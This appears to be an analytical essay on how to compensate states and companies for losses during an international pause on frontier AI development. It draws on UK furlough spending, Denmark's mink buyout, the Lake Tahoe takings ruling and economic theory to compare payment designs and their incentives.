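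The final cost is fairly close to these estimates only because two large errors offset each other. A cost of £84 billion over the eight months from March to October would have averaged £10.5 billion a month. The scheme lasted more than twice as long but cost about £3.6 billion a month, because many businesses reopened between lockdowns. Funders of an AI pause could not rely on errors offsetting each other in this way, since a longer pause would not necessarily cost less each year.

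By October 2020 the OBR expected the scheme to cost £54.5 billion in total by the end of that month, when it was due to close. It had cost about £43 billion by that date, but the extensions added another £26 billion.

HMRC's short-term forecasts were also poor. In November 2020 it expected to spend £10.8 billion in November and December, but spent £6.0 billion. In December it forecast £5.8 billion for the first three months of 2021, but a third lockdown raised the cost to £11.8 billion. In February 2021 it forecast £15.4 billion for the scheme's last six months; those months cost £8.6 billion. Frequent reviews let the government correct its budget, but even a three-month forecast could miss about half the cost.

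### Jobs saved and money spent on safe jobs

HM Treasury and HMRC estimate that furlough directly protected about four million jobs. They compared people who joined a payroll in time to qualify with people who joined too late, and calculated that the scheme protected 3.7 million jobs up to April 2021. A survey of employers implied 4.4 million. Pope and Shearer, in *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme*, give a much higher figure of around eight million. All these figures are uncertain because no one can observe what would have happened without the scheme.

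If four million is right, about two thirds of the furloughed jobs would have survived anyway. Some of those workers would otherwise have lost hours or pay, so the money spent on them was not all wasted. The official evaluation puts deadweight, the money spent on outcomes that would have happened anyway, at only £3.3 billion, or 4.7 percent of spending. It counts as deadweight only grants to employers who would neither have closed nor cut more jobs without the scheme, and whose sales had not fallen because of the pandemic. An employer whose sales fell slightly is therefore treated as having needed the whole grant.

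The National Audit Office also describes a broader measure, based on a survey in which 15 percent of employers on the scheme reported no fall in sales. Fifteen percent of spending up to October 2020 would be £6.5 billion. But most of those employers said they would have closed or cut jobs without the money. They had some reason to exaggerate, so any estimate of waste depends on how much weight their answers are given.

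The early months seem to have been better value. Between March and October 2020, furlough protected an estimated 3.4 million jobs at a cost of about £43 billion, or £13,000 a job. Over the next six months it protected another 300,000 for about £20 billion, or £67,000 a job. These figures exaggerate the decline in value, because the method counts a job only once even if furlough saved it in both periods.

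Pope and Shearer supported closing the scheme on time in September 2021, even though it still covered many jobs. They wanted any extension limited to industries, such as aviation, that still faced restrictions. The Institute for Government warned that by then furlough could be slowing the movement of workers to growing businesses. The official evaluation later found only a small effect of this kind.

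### Redundancies and the late extension

HM Treasury and HMRC estimate that each additional percentage point of wages employers had to pay reduced the number of furloughed jobs by 3 percent. A ten-point increase would therefore reduce the number by about a quarter. But the estimate does not distinguish between people who went back to work and people who lost their jobs.

Redundancies rose from August 2020 and peaked in October at 14.5 per 1,000 employees, higher than in the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. That month employers were paying their largest share of furlough costs and expected the scheme to end. The evaluation attributes the peak to several causes, including the pandemic and perhaps the employer contributions. Some employers must have decided on redundancies earlier, because they had to consult staff first.

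The expected closure probably contributed as well. An employer that could not afford its staff without furlough had to plan for 31 October weeks in advance, and an extension announced that day came too late to change decisions it had already carried out. The evaluation does not separate this effect from the others, so how many jobs an earlier extension would have saved is unclear. The Scottish Government's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)*, a paper on the case for extending the scheme, estimated that keeping furlough open could mean 61,000 fewer people out of work in Scotland in early 2021, at a cost of about £850 million, or £14,000 for each person kept out of unemployment.

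The evidence that the second taper changed employers' behaviour is weaker. According to the National Audit Office, the share of eligible employees on furlough fell by 55 percent in the three months before the taper began and by 39 percent in the three months after. Most people were probably leaving furlough because businesses were reopening, though the taper may have encouraged some employers to act early. Among employers who had stopped claiming before July 2021 and knew about the coming change, 24 percent said they had brought staff back in response, and 2 percent said they had made staff redundant.

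### Why economists recommend falling benefits, and why some disagree

Economists have studied declining payments mainly in unemployment insurance. An insurer wants to support people who have lost their jobs without discouraging them from looking for work, but it cannot see how hard they look. In *The Optimal Payment of Unemployment Insurance Benefits over Time* (1979), Steven Shavell and Laurence Weiss asked how an insurer should spread a fixed budget over a period of unemployment.

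If people have no savings and cannot affect their chances of finding work, benefits should stay level. Under the square-root rule used earlier for states that dislike risk, payments of 8 and then 2 are worth the same to the recipient as two payments of 4.5. The unequal payments cost the funder 10 instead of 9, so it wastes a tenth of its money.

If people can find work sooner by searching harder, benefits should fall the longer someone is unemployed. Someone who expects a cut in the seventh month has a reason to search during the first six, because finding a job by then avoids it. A cut in the first month comes before searching could have helped, so it makes the person poorer without giving them the same incentive. Savings complicate this result, because people who can support themselves at first may need more help later.

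*Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (1997), by Hugo Hopenhayn and Juan Pablo Nicolini, also recommends falling benefits, along with a tax on later wages that usually rises the longer the person was unemployed. The tax provides part of the incentive to find work, so benefits don't need to fall as steeply.

Economists have since disputed the case for declining payments. In *Liquidity and Insurance for the Unemployed*, Robert Shimer and Iván Werning (2008) found that constant benefits are ideal or nearly ideal if workers can save and borrow freely. In *The Optimal Timing of Unemployment Benefits*, Kolsrud, Landais and colleagues (2018) used Swedish records to show that early benefits discouraged people from finding work at least as much as later ones, and that people spent less the longer they were unemployed. Cutting later payments would therefore hurt people more than cutting early ones, without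 a larger gain in incentives, so they found no support for a declining schedule.

### What a state can change during a pause

The case for reducing unemployment benefits over time depends on recipients being able to end their own claims by finding work. A state that retrains its AI engineers, however, is still bound by the pause. British employers had the same problem in November 2020, when restaurant owners could not reopen however much furlough cost them.

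A state can still reduce some of its losses by moving engineers and investment into other industries and using its data centres for permitted work. Falling payments might encourage this, whereas Canada's fairly level support gave fishery workers little financial reason to leave. Moving engineers to other industries would also make it harder for the state to restart AI development quickly, which would make the pause more stable.

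However, the state cannot recover the benefits it would have had from better AI, and this loss may grow every year. Suppose a state loses $10 billion a year, of which $4 billion comes from workers and equipment that it could move to other uses within five years and $6 billion is forgone benefits. If only the compensation for the $4 billion tapers, the state still receives $6 billion a year from the sixth year. If the whole payment tapers to nothing, the state receives no compensation but still loses at least $6 billion a year, even after adapting as fully as it can.

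A state could also respond to falling payments by breaking the pause. Take Gan's payoffs for the follower: 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for being caught in time. Let q be the chance of timely discovery and x a payment that the follower loses if it cheats. Cooperation is worthwhile for the follower if

2.5 + x ≥ 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q),

which simplifies to x ≥ 0.7 − 2.2q. At a 32 percent chance of discovery, almost no payment is necessary. At 20 percent the follower needs 0.26, and at 10 percent it needs 0.48. Since q falls during a long pause unless the countries spend more on monitoring, the payments may have to rise just when a declining schedule would reduce them.

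Some recipients might have a vote on whether the exit criteria have been met. Falling payments would give them a reason to end the pause sooner. They could do this by financing safety research, which would help everyone, but it would be cheaper to vote that the criteria have been met before they have.

### Three reasons to reduce payments

A taper can encourage recipients to adapt, match a loss that is shrinking anyway, or limit what the funder owes. British officials combined these aims. By January 2021 they wanted to reduce costs and help the economy adjust, and they described tapering as "the simplest approach to avoid a cliff-edge exit". They had found no other country that tapered its support in this way. An AI agreement should keep the three aims separate, because they call for different responses if the pause lasts longer than expected.

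A taper meant to encourage adaptation should apply only to losses the recipient can reduce, and the recipient should know the schedule in advance. If the pause runs longer than expected, the funder has little reason to restore these payments, because the engineers should already have moved to other work.

When a loss shrinks over time, payments should follow measurements of the loss instead of a fixed schedule. Compensation for idle chips, for example, could fall with a price index for chips of that age and stop falling if a shortage kept rental prices high. British officials lacked timely, reliable figures on employers' sales, so they reduced furlough payments for everyone.

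The British government used a measured loss in the last round of a separate scheme for the self-employed. People whose turnover had fallen by at least 30 percent could claim 80 percent of their usual profits, while those with smaller falls could claim 30 percent. That round cost £2.5 billion less than it would have if people had claimed at the previous rate, though some of the saving came from the economy reopening. The National Audit Office concluded that even a test based on claimants' own estimates is usually better than no test. A compensation fund could ask states for similar declarations, but it would need inspectors or independent data to check them, because each state would be claiming billions.

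A taper can also limit the funder's total cost, since payments that fall by a fixed percentage every year add up to a finite sum however long the pause lasts. But the recipient's loss may not fall as the payments do, which would leave the recipient bearing more of the cost of a long pause. It would probably ask for higher payments in the early years or refuse to join.

Declining payments may not keep costs limited once the restriction outlasts the schedule. Britain raised its payments again when a new lockdown came, and Canada ended its main cod programme early but then paid recipients for the missing months. Both governments were paying their own voters, so the funders of an AI pause might find it easier to refuse to pay more. Refusing would save money but give the recipient a stronger reason to leave the pause.

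The parties could avoid an abrupt reversal like Britain's by linking the taper to the restriction. For example, payments could start to fall only after the parties raised the limit on training compute. The recipient would then keep its full payment through a long pause, but the funder would again have an open-ended liability.

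## Paying for a temporary ban as if it were permanent, or not at all

A government can also avoid an open-ended liability by paying the same amount however long the restriction lasts. It can pay at the start as if the loss were permanent, or pay nothing because the loss is temporary. In 2021 Denmark offered to buy out its mink farmers during a ban that lasted two years. An agency stopped landowners around Lake Tahoe from building for 32 months, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that this did not automatically entitle them to compensation.

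### A two-year ban and nine years of earnings

On 4 November 2020 the Danish government announced that farmers had to kill every mink in the country, about 15 million animals. The coronavirus had spread through the farms and mutated, and health officials feared that vaccines might work less well against the new variants. Ministers had no legal authority to order the killing of healthy herds. In December parliament banned keeping mink until the end of 2021, and a year later it extended the ban to the end of 2022.

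In January 2021 the Danish government and four other parties agreed to pay full compensation for the mink ban, whether or not it counted as expropriation under the constitution (Finansministeriet, *Aftale om erstatning mv. til minkavlerne og følgeerhverv berørt af COVID-19*, 2021). Farmers therefore did not have to prove that a temporary ban had taken their property.

The ban was temporary in law, but the cull had removed what farmers needed to restart. According to Hansen's University of Copenhagen study, *Det danske minkerhverv*, Danish breeding animals were relatively free of disease and produced better fur than most foreign ones. Farmers also depended on shared feed suppliers, pelting plants and an auction house, none of which could stay in business without mink. The parties therefore offered farmers the full value of their businesses so that they could leave the industry.

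Keeping some breeding animals might have been possible. The government relied on a risk assessment by the public health institute, but one of its directors later said nobody had asked the institute specifically about the breeding stock. A veterinary consortium thought farmers could keep a small stock safely. The loss was permanent partly because of how ministers carried out the ban. Governments could make the same mistake in an AI pause by scrapping equipment they only needed to switch off.

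Assessors calculated each farm's yearly earnings by multiplying the number of skins it produced by the difference between a skin's price and its production cost. They counted nine years of these earnings, from 2022 to 2030, discounted them at 5.14 percent, the industry's average cost of capital, and added what the barns and cages would still have been worth in 2030. Farmers received a separate payment for the animals killed in 2020. A farmer who accepted full compensation could not use the same barns and cages for mink again.

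At that discount rate, nine years of level earnings are worth about 7.1 times one year's earnings. The ban stopped two seasons of production, which would have been worth about 1.9 times one year's earnings, while a permanent loss of earnings would have been worth 19.5 times. Hansen notes that the parties gave no detailed reason for choosing nine years. Many farmers had spent years learning skills that were now useless, but others could find new work fairly easily.

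The price of a skin was just as contentious. The parties set it at 332.75 kroner, the average for 2010 to 2019 excluding the highest and lowest years. They chose a long period because fur prices rise and fall in cycles. But prices had been falling since 2015, and the number of farms had dropped by 28 percent in four years. A question published by the Danish parliament, Folketinget, quotes university economists who called the 2019 price level unsustainable for most fur farmers.

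Under the same agreement, the state paid at most 250 kroner a skin for the animals killed in 2020. A farm with costs of 250 kroner a skin would have made no profit at that price, but a profit of about 83 kroner a skin at the price used for the following nine years. If the long-run price was too high, the state was paying some farms for profits they would not have made.

### Why almost nobody chose to wait

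Farmers who hoped to restart could choose a dormancy scheme instead. The state would compensate them for their breeding animals and pay their fixed costs, including maintenance, while the ban lasted. It would not pay for their buildings or machines, since they were keeping them. The scheme could last until the end of 2022. If the ban was extended beyond 2021, farmers in the scheme could switch to the buyout, and the state would deduct what it had already paid them for fixed costs.

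Only 13 farmers applied for dormancy, according to Respect for Animals' *Only 1% of Denmark’s Fur Farmers Want To Restart Mink Farming*, a campaign group's summary of official figures. The Local reported that 1,246 applied for the buyout. (Later counts differ slightly. In May 2022 Medical Xpress gave 15 and 1,243.)

The fur breeders' association had advised its members against dormancy because it expected the companies they shared, such as feed suppliers and auction houses, to disappear for good. These companies need many customers, so every farmer who took the buyout made this more likely. A farmer who wanted to wait therefore had to consider whether enough others would wait too. AI companies could face a similar choice if they relied on the same suppliers and most of their competitors accepted a buyout.

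The government let the ban expire on 1 January 2023. Health authorities had found little risk in resuming "significantly reduced mink production" with precautions against infection, according to Inquirer's *Denmark to allow mink breeding again from 2023*. The buyout had helped keep production low, because so few farmers intended to return. A buyout would help less in an AI pause, since a single developer could build a dangerous system after all the others had left.

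In October 2024 Denmark had 13 active mink businesses on five properties, with about 34,000 animals, according to a ministerial answer from Folketinget. Two years later seven farms were left, and the government decided to close them. The EU had added mink to its list of invasive species, and ministers chose not to apply for an exemption. All Danish mink farming must end by August 2029, according to B.T.'s *Regeringen stopper al minkavl i Danmark* (2026).

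A member of parliament told B.T. that the previous government had estimated the cost of closing the remaining mink farms at around 14 million kroner, but the bill may be larger. Wolfenberg (2026), in *DD-beskyldning om tillidsbrud i regeringens kovending i minksagen*, reports that compensation for more than 200 mink farmers is unknown and that the minister could not explain the basis or size of any payment.

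Paying as if the ban were permanent looks less extravagant in hindsight, because the EU rules would have forced the industry to close by 2029 anyway. But Denmark might have fought harder for an exemption with a thousand farms still to protect.

### A fixed promise with a rising cost

The buyout largely freed the Danish state from the risk of a long ban, but the state could still misjudge what the farms were worth. Hansen gives the estimates that accompanied the agreement.

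| Item | Estimate in January 2021 (million kroner) |
|---|---|
| Farmers' lost earnings from 2022 to 2030, with barns and equipment | 8,900 |
| Animals killed in 2020 | 1,800–2,800 |
| Businesses that depended on mink farming | 3,000–4,000 |
| Demolition | 1,500–2,700 |
| Dormancy scheme | 60 |
| Other | 310 |
| Total | 15,570–18,770 |

By early 2026 the estimate had reached 29.1 billion kroner (about €3.9 billion), according to B.T.'s *Sidste minkavlere må vente til 2028 for at få erstatningssag afgjort* (2026). That is 55 percent above the top of the original range. The comparison is slightly unfair because the later total includes administration and bonuses for killing the animals quickly, which the original estimate mostly left out.

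The closure payments to farmers and dependent businesses are easier to compare. The food ministry, Fødevareministeriet (2025), reports that their estimated cost rose from 12.9 billion to 17.3 billion kroner. The estimate rose mainly because officials had underestimated farmers' profits, not because of new recipients or a new method of calculation. Farms had lower production costs than officials had assumed, which alone added 3.3 billion kroner, according to a parliamentary question in Folketinget.

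Extending the ban, by contrast, cost very little. Fødevareministeriet (2021) budgeted another 60 million kroner for dormancy in 2022, about 0.2 percent of the latest total. If the ban had lasted ten years, the state would have owed nothing more to the farmers who had taken the buyout.

The state auditors pointed out in Rigsrevisionen's *Revisionen af statsregnskabet for 2025* (2026) that the remaining bill was uncertain. The ministry had set aside 9.1 billion kroner, but by the end of 2025 officials had decided only 425 of about 950 cases involving businesses that had mink in 2020. The farmers, the authorities or both had appealed against 88 of those decisions. The auditors found that the ministry had calculated the provision according to the accounting rules, and they did not accuse it of overpaying.

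Journalists were harsher. One headline, which a member of parliament put to the minister, suggested that farmers could receive ten billion kroner too much (Fødevareministeriet, 2024). The appeals commission gave critics some support when it reduced nine of the first ten awards it reviewed, according to Folketinget. Ten cases are too few to show that the other awards were also too high, particularly since people do not appeal at random.

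The buyout is also taking far longer to settle than the ban lasted. The Local reported that the last farmers might have to wait until the end of 2024, but officials now expect to finish in the third quarter of 2028. Even if an international fund promised a single payment, the parties could spend years arguing about the amount unless they agreed on the valuation method and the data before the pause began.

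### Thirty-two months without compensation at Lake Tahoe

The restriction on landowners at Lake Tahoe was much more like a conditional pause. The lake, on the California-Nevada border, was losing its clarity because soil and nutrients from building sites washed into it and fed algae. In 1980 the two states, with Congress's approval, required the Tahoe Regional Planning Agency to set environmental standards and write a new development plan. From August 1981 the agency stopped almost all building on the most sensitive land until the plan was ready. It missed its deadline, extended the freeze and adopted the plan in April 1984, 32 months after the freeze began.

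Several hundred owners of vacant lots sued for compensation under the Takings Clause. Courts have long applied it to some regulations that leave the property in its owner's hands, as well as to outright seizures. The landowners relied on two earlier Supreme Court rulings:

- In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), a flood had destroyed a church's campground, and the county then banned rebuilding there under an interim ordinance. The Court ruled that if a regulation takes all use of a property, the government must pay for the time it was in force, even if it later withdraws the regulation. Such temporary takings were "not different in kind from permanent takings".
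- In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court ruled that a regulation which permanently removes all economic use of land is generally a taking, without any need to weigh other circumstances.

The landowners argued that the 32-month freeze had removed all economic use of their lots while it lasted, so the agency had to pay. The Court rejected this argument six to three in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that *First English* settled what a government owes once a taking has occurred, but not whether one has occurred. The Court had not decided that question in the church's case, and a California court later found that the county had not taken the church's property.

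The majority also refused to treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property. An owner still has the land for all future years, and it recovers its value when the freeze ends. The trial court had found that owners around the lake waited an average of 25 years between buying a lot and building on it, so a 32-month delay disrupted fewer plans than one might expect.

Stevens also worried that if governments had to pay compensation for every delay from the first day, they would rush their decisions or give up on planning pauses altogether. An AI pause could create the same pressure, because a government that owed its AI companies more each month would have a reason to declare the exit criteria met before they were.

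The Court left judges to decide case by case whether a moratorium is a taking, weighing factors including the owner's loss, reasonable expectations and the length of the delay. Stevens accepted that courts should perhaps view a moratorium of more than a year with "special skepticism", but he would not make one year a fixed limit. The trial court had found that 32 months was a reasonable time to write this plan.

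Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected in dissent that a government could avoid paying by calling a ban temporary and then extending it repeatedly. The owners had waited almost six years, because California sued over the 1984 plan and a court order blocked building until there was a new plan in 1987. The majority considered only the first 32 months. The "permanent" ban in *Lucas*, by contrast, had lasted less than two years before the state changed the law. Justice Clarence Thomas added that it was little comfort to owners to hear that their land would eventually recover its value.

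Rehnquist's objection is particularly strong for a pause with exit criteria, because the pause continues until the criteria are met, without anyone having to extend it. If compensation depended on whether the pause was classed as temporary when it began, owners might get nothing for a halt that outlasted their equipment.

### When a temporary loss becomes permanent

The Danish and American cases suggest that the length of a ban matters less than what is left when it ends. The vacant lots in the American case were still there after 32 months, while the Danish mink herds were gone on the first day. AI chips fall between the two because they survive a pause but lose value during it.

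If an asset's yearly income falls at a rate d and the discount rate is r, a pause that stops all of this income for T years destroys a share 1 − e^(−(r+d)T) of the asset's value. The rate d is zero for land with a steady income and about 0.4 for chips, under the earlier assumption that their income drops by about a third each year. With r at 3 percent, the shares destroyed are as follows.

| Length of the pause | Share of land's value lost | Share of idle chips' value lost |
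|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 35% |
| 32 months | 8% | 68% |
| 5 years | 14% | 88% |
| 10 years | 26% | 99% |

A pause would have to last 23 years to halve the value of the land, but only about 19 months to halve the value of the chips. Even a pause of 17.2 months, Gan's minimum for the safety research, would destroy 46 percent of the chips' value. The argument that property recovers its value when a freeze ends is convincing for land, but it mostly fails for chips, because they keep ageing during the freeze.

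These figures overstate the loss if owners can still use their chips for permitted work, or if the pause stops the supply of better chips. If the chips' income fell by only a fifth each year, an idle chip would take about 33 months to lose half its value.

The calculation also omits some of what a company needs to restart. Danish farmers kept their barns but had no breeding animals, and their suppliers were closing. An AI laboratory might keep its data centre but lose its engineers, and it would then need years to recover even if its chips still had value.

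A contract could handle this uncertainty with a version of the Danish rule for switching from dormancy to the buyout. At first, the fund would pay owners for the income their chips lost. Once the chips had lost an agreed share of their initial value, perhaps half, the owner could hand them over and claim the full initial value, minus the payments already received. This would cap the fund's total payment for these chips, however long the pause lasted. The parties would need to agree on the initial value in advance, or they could end up arguing over it, as happened in Denmark over the price of a skin.

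### What a state owes its own companies

A government that joined a pause might owe money to companies at home before any international fund existed. Scher and colleagues expect the United States to pay for chips it takes into monitored facilities, but the country might owe nothing to owners who kept their chips and could not use them as they wished.

American law gives those owners weaker protection than landowners. In *Lucas* the Court warned that owners of personal property, meaning things other than land and buildings, should expect that new regulation might make it worthless. During the Second World War the government closed gold mines it considered inessential so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent work. The mines stayed shut for almost three years. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court refused the owners compensation because the government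 had not taken possession of the mines or used them. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court ruled that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, just as it must for land.

Two states could therefore impose the same pause on the same chips and owe their companies very different sums. If an international fund reimbursed whatever each state owed at home, it would pay more to states with generous laws. It would also encourage states to be generous, since foreign funders would pay. Danish politicians promised full compensation before learning whether the law required it, and domestic commissions then decided most of the awards. If other countries had agreed to reimburse Denmark, they would have had to cover the increase of more than 10 billion kroner in its estimates without any say in the price of a skin.

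Funders would also need to avoid paying for the same loss twice. Suppose a pause costs a company $3 billion in profits, and its government pays it $3 billion. If the company's owners live in that country, the country has still lost $3 billion, because the compensation only moved money from taxpayers to shareholders. A government that claimed both the lost profits and the compensation would be asking for $6 billion. If the owners live abroad, most of the profits would have gone to them rather than to the country, but compensating them would be a real cost to it.

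The fund could avoid much of this by paying states only for losses on the fund's own list, whatever they had promised their companies, as the Multilateral Fund does for the ozone treaty. The Danish agreement has a useful test for such a list. A business that supplied mink farmers generally qualified only if more than half its sales came from Danish mink production and it could not readily switch to other work.

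## Five payment designs tested on the same pause

Governments have paid for restrictions in many ways, but what they spent depended as much on the price of oil or mink as on the payment plan. Applying each plan to the same pause makes them easier to compare. Here the recipient loses $10 billion a year and the discount rate is 3 percent. As before, the pause is equally likely to be fast, lasting 2 years on average, or slow, lasting 20. Costs and losses are present values on the first day unless otherwise stated.

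### What each design costs

Full payment until the pause ends is roughly what KEDO promised in oil. By the earlier formula, C/(r + λ), its expected cost is $71.9 billion, the average of $18.9 billion in the fast case and $125 billion in the slow one. A pause that never ended would cost $333 billion.

A fund could instead promise at most $50 billion, much as Canada gave its second cod programme a fixed budget. At $10 billion a year, the money lasts five years. The chance that the pause lasts longer than that is ½e^(−2.5) + ½e^(−0.25), or 43 percent. Because the fund pays only for the first five years, the expected cost in each case is the open-ended cost multiplied by 1 − e^(−5(r + λ)). That comes to $17.5 billion in the fast case, $41.2 billion in the slow case and $29.4 billion on average.

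If payments fall continuously at 15 percent a year, more slowly than they did under Britain's furlough scheme, that rate is added to r and λ in the denominator. The expected cost is then the average of 10/0.68 and 10/0.23, or $29.1 billion. Even an endless pause would cost the funder at most 10/0.18, or $55.6 billion. But the yearly payment drops to $4.7 billion after five years and $2.2 billion after ten, while the recipient still loses $10 billion a year.

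With three-year replenishments, as in the ozone fund, donors commit at most $30 billion at a time. Suppose each renewal has an 80 percent chance of approval, and the payments stop for good after the first refusal. A 12-year pause requires three renewals, so the recipient's chance of full cover is 0.8³, or 51 percent. The expected cost of each three-year term is 0.8e^(−3(r + λ)) times that of the term before. The total expected cost is $17.9 billion in the fast case, $71.9 billion in the slow case and $44.9 billion on average.

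A buyout, like the one Denmark offered its mink farmers, would pay the recipient its expected loss of $71.9 billion. But if the pause lasted exactly two years, the recipient would lose only $19.4 billion and be overpaid by $52.5 billion. If the pause lasted exactly 20 years, the recipient would lose $150.4 billion and be underpaid by $78.5 billion.

| Design | Expected cost to the funder | Highest possible cost | Expected loss left to the recipient | Paid in a 2-year pause | Paid in a 20-year pause |
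|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment until the end | 71.9 | 333 | 0 | 19.4 | 150.4 |
| Fixed pot of $50 billion | 29.4 | 46.4 | 42.6 | 19.4 | 46.4 |
| Payments falling 15% a year | 29.1 | 55.6 | 42.8 | 16.8 | 54.0 |
| Three-year replenishments | 44.9 | 333 | 27.0 | 19.4 | 93.4 on average |
| Buyout | 71.9 | 71.9 | 0 on average | 71.9 | 71.9 |

(All figures are in billions of dollars. The fixed pot costs less than $50 billion because the funder pays it out over five years.)

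The fixed pot and the falling payments cost the funder almost the same on average, but they suit different recipients. The fixed pot covers the whole loss in the 57 percent of pauses that end within five years. The falling payments add up to more than the fixed pot only if the pause lasts longer than about ten years, so a state that expected a long pause might prefer them.

The buyout covers about eight years of losses, and there is a 66 percent chance that the pause ends sooner, so the recipient would probably gain. But if the pause never ended, the buyout could fall $261 billion short. A government that couldn't survive that shortfall politically might refuse a price that was fair on average.

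These results depend heavily on the assumption of even odds. If the slow case had a 70 percent chance, full payment would cost $93 billion, but the fixed pot would cost $34 billion and the falling payments $35 billion. The two capped designs protect the funder from a mistaken forecast by leaving most of the extra loss to the recipient.

### Who gains from ending the pause

A funder that pays the recipient's full loss saves $10 billion for each year cut from the pause. If it has a vote on the exit criteria, it has a reason to declare them met early. It could save the same money and keep the safety benefits by letting the payments lapse while the pause continued. If the recipient cannot easily leave, the funder is more tempted to let the payments lapse than to end the pause early.

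A recipient gains from a longer pause only if the payment exceeds its loss. At $12 billion a year, it would gain $2 billion from each further year, worth $25 billion over a slow pause. It might then vote against ending the pause or withhold useful safety research. At $8 billion a year, it would do better by leaving or pushing for the pause to end early. Since nobody can measure the loss exactly, the funders may not know whether a recipient would benefit from prolonging the pause or from ending it.

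The buyout reverses these interests. Once the funder has paid, it owes no more compensation however long the pause lasts, while the recipient loses another $10 billion each year. Under the fixed pot, the funder has a financial reason to end the pause during the first five years, and the recipient has one after that.

Companies would have their own reasons to influence the decision to end the pause. Finke expects those with a stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet the exit conditions, whether or not doing so serves the conditions' purpose. Others might spend money to keep the agreement in force after safe development became possible. If the condition was a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted a longer pause could cause an incident. If the pause could end only once a particular state joined a global AI project, that state could prolong the pause by staying out, and would profit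 from doing so if it was being overpaid.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

A government may make a promise sincerely and later find that keeping it is no longer its best choice. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with houses on a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them, so they build anyway.

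Patents, another of their examples, are a closer match for compensation. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent. Once an invention exists, society would benefit if everyone could copy it freely, so a government that looked only at the present would cancel the patent.

Kydland and Prescott show the general problem with two periods. Let S measure how well society does, π₂ be the government's policy in the second period, and x₁ and x₂ be people's decisions in each period. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how those decisions respond to policy. A government that plans π₂ at the start should choose it so that

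∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The last term is the effect of the expected policy on what people do in the first period. By the second period they have already acted, so a government that chooses again drops this term and usually picks a different policy. Even a government that considers the whole future can do this, because the effect is now in the past.

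In an AI pause, π₂ could be the payment due in year six and x₁ the recipient's decision to join. The promise of payment helps persuade the recipient to join, but by year six it has already joined, so the funder's best choice is to pay only enough to keep it in the pause. The funder might still pay in full to protect its reputation, particularly if it hoped to make similar agreements later.

### How little a funder could pay

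The less the recipient would get by leaving, the further the funder could cut the payment. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) analyse this problem in business contracts in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, and credit the economist Victor Goldberg with calling it "hold up".

Their example is a printing press whose owner serves a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the press and $1,500 for running it. Once the press is installed, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can therefore find an excuse to cut its payment to just above $3,500, and the owner will still earn more by accepting than by switching customers. The owner can similarly force the price up by threatening to stop printing when the publisher has no other press available.

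Suppose a recipient could recover $6 billion of its $10 billion yearly loss by leaving the pause. A funder that had promised $10 billion a year could then cut the payment to just over $6 billion, and the recipient would still stay. If the recipient had surrendered its chip clusters and could recover nothing by leaving, the funder could stop paying.

Klein and colleagues point out that businesses afraid of being held up avoid specialised investments and pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise need. A state might similarly keep its AI engineers and data centres ready for a restart. This would protect it against the funder but make the pause less stable.

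Each new negotiation can again discourage investment. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, explains that negotiators give smaller emission allowances to countries with plenty of clean energy, because those countries can cut emissions cheaply. Countries that expect this invest less in clean energy before the talks. In Harstad's model, a series of short climate agreements can leave everyone worse off than no agreement.

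Three-year replenishments could discourage adaptation in the same way. A state that had moved its engineers to other industries would have a smaller loss to show at the next round, and donors could offer it less. Harstad finds that agreements should last longer when this problem is more serious and should be shorter when the future is more uncertain. Both conditions would apply to an AI pause. Harstad also suggests keeping the old terms in place until the parties agree on new ones, so that nobody has to bargain under the threat of getting nothing.

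Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, find that the prospect of repeated hold-ups can also make joining a climate treaty more attractive, because only large coalitions commit to long agreements.

### Why funders may wait

A funder might not even make the first payment while the recipient is already holding back. Harstad's *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (2013) models a buyer who wants a forest to survive and an owner who is tempted to cut it down. If the owner expects to be paid soon, it keeps the forest, but then the buyer has no reason to pay yet. In equilibrium, the buyer pays with some probability in each period and the owner cuts with some probability, so the forest may be lost even though both would gain from a sale.

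Harstad gives an example from the Solomon Islands, where villagers agreed to protect bottlenose dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars from a conservation group. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900 dolphins.

The model also predicts that owners will try to make cutting more valuable, because this makes the buyer more likely to pay. A state that expected compensation for an AI pause could expand its AI industry before the talks. Negotiators could discourage this by basing payments on the industry as it stood before anyone had proposed compensation.

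Harstad (2016) compares buying a forest to protect it with renting it for a limited time. Both arrangements fail for similar reasons, but renting is better if the owner would gain a lot by cutting and the buyer would find the forest expensive to guard. Frontier AI probably meets both conditions, since development is valuable and a foreign government would struggle to police it. This favours yearly payments over an immediate buyout. But the comparison is loose, because a treaty can oblige funders to pay on a set date, while Harstad's buyer can always wait.

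### Money set aside in advance

The funder could place the money in escrow, where a third party holds it and releases it under agreed conditions. Each payment would then need no new vote. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* (Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler, 2021) proposes a similar arrangement for emissions. Countries pay into a fund at the start. The fund invests the money and each year returns part of it to them according to how much they have cut emissions. A country that leaves loses its claim to later payments, so nobody has to collect a fine from it.

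In a numerical version of their model, a fund of less than 0.5 percent of world GDP is enough to keep every country in a treaty with modest targets. They reject an alternative in which the fund returns all deposits if even one country refuses to join. The remaining countries would do better to go ahead without that country, so the threat to abandon the scheme is not credible. An AI fund that depended on every rich country paying its share would have the same weakness.

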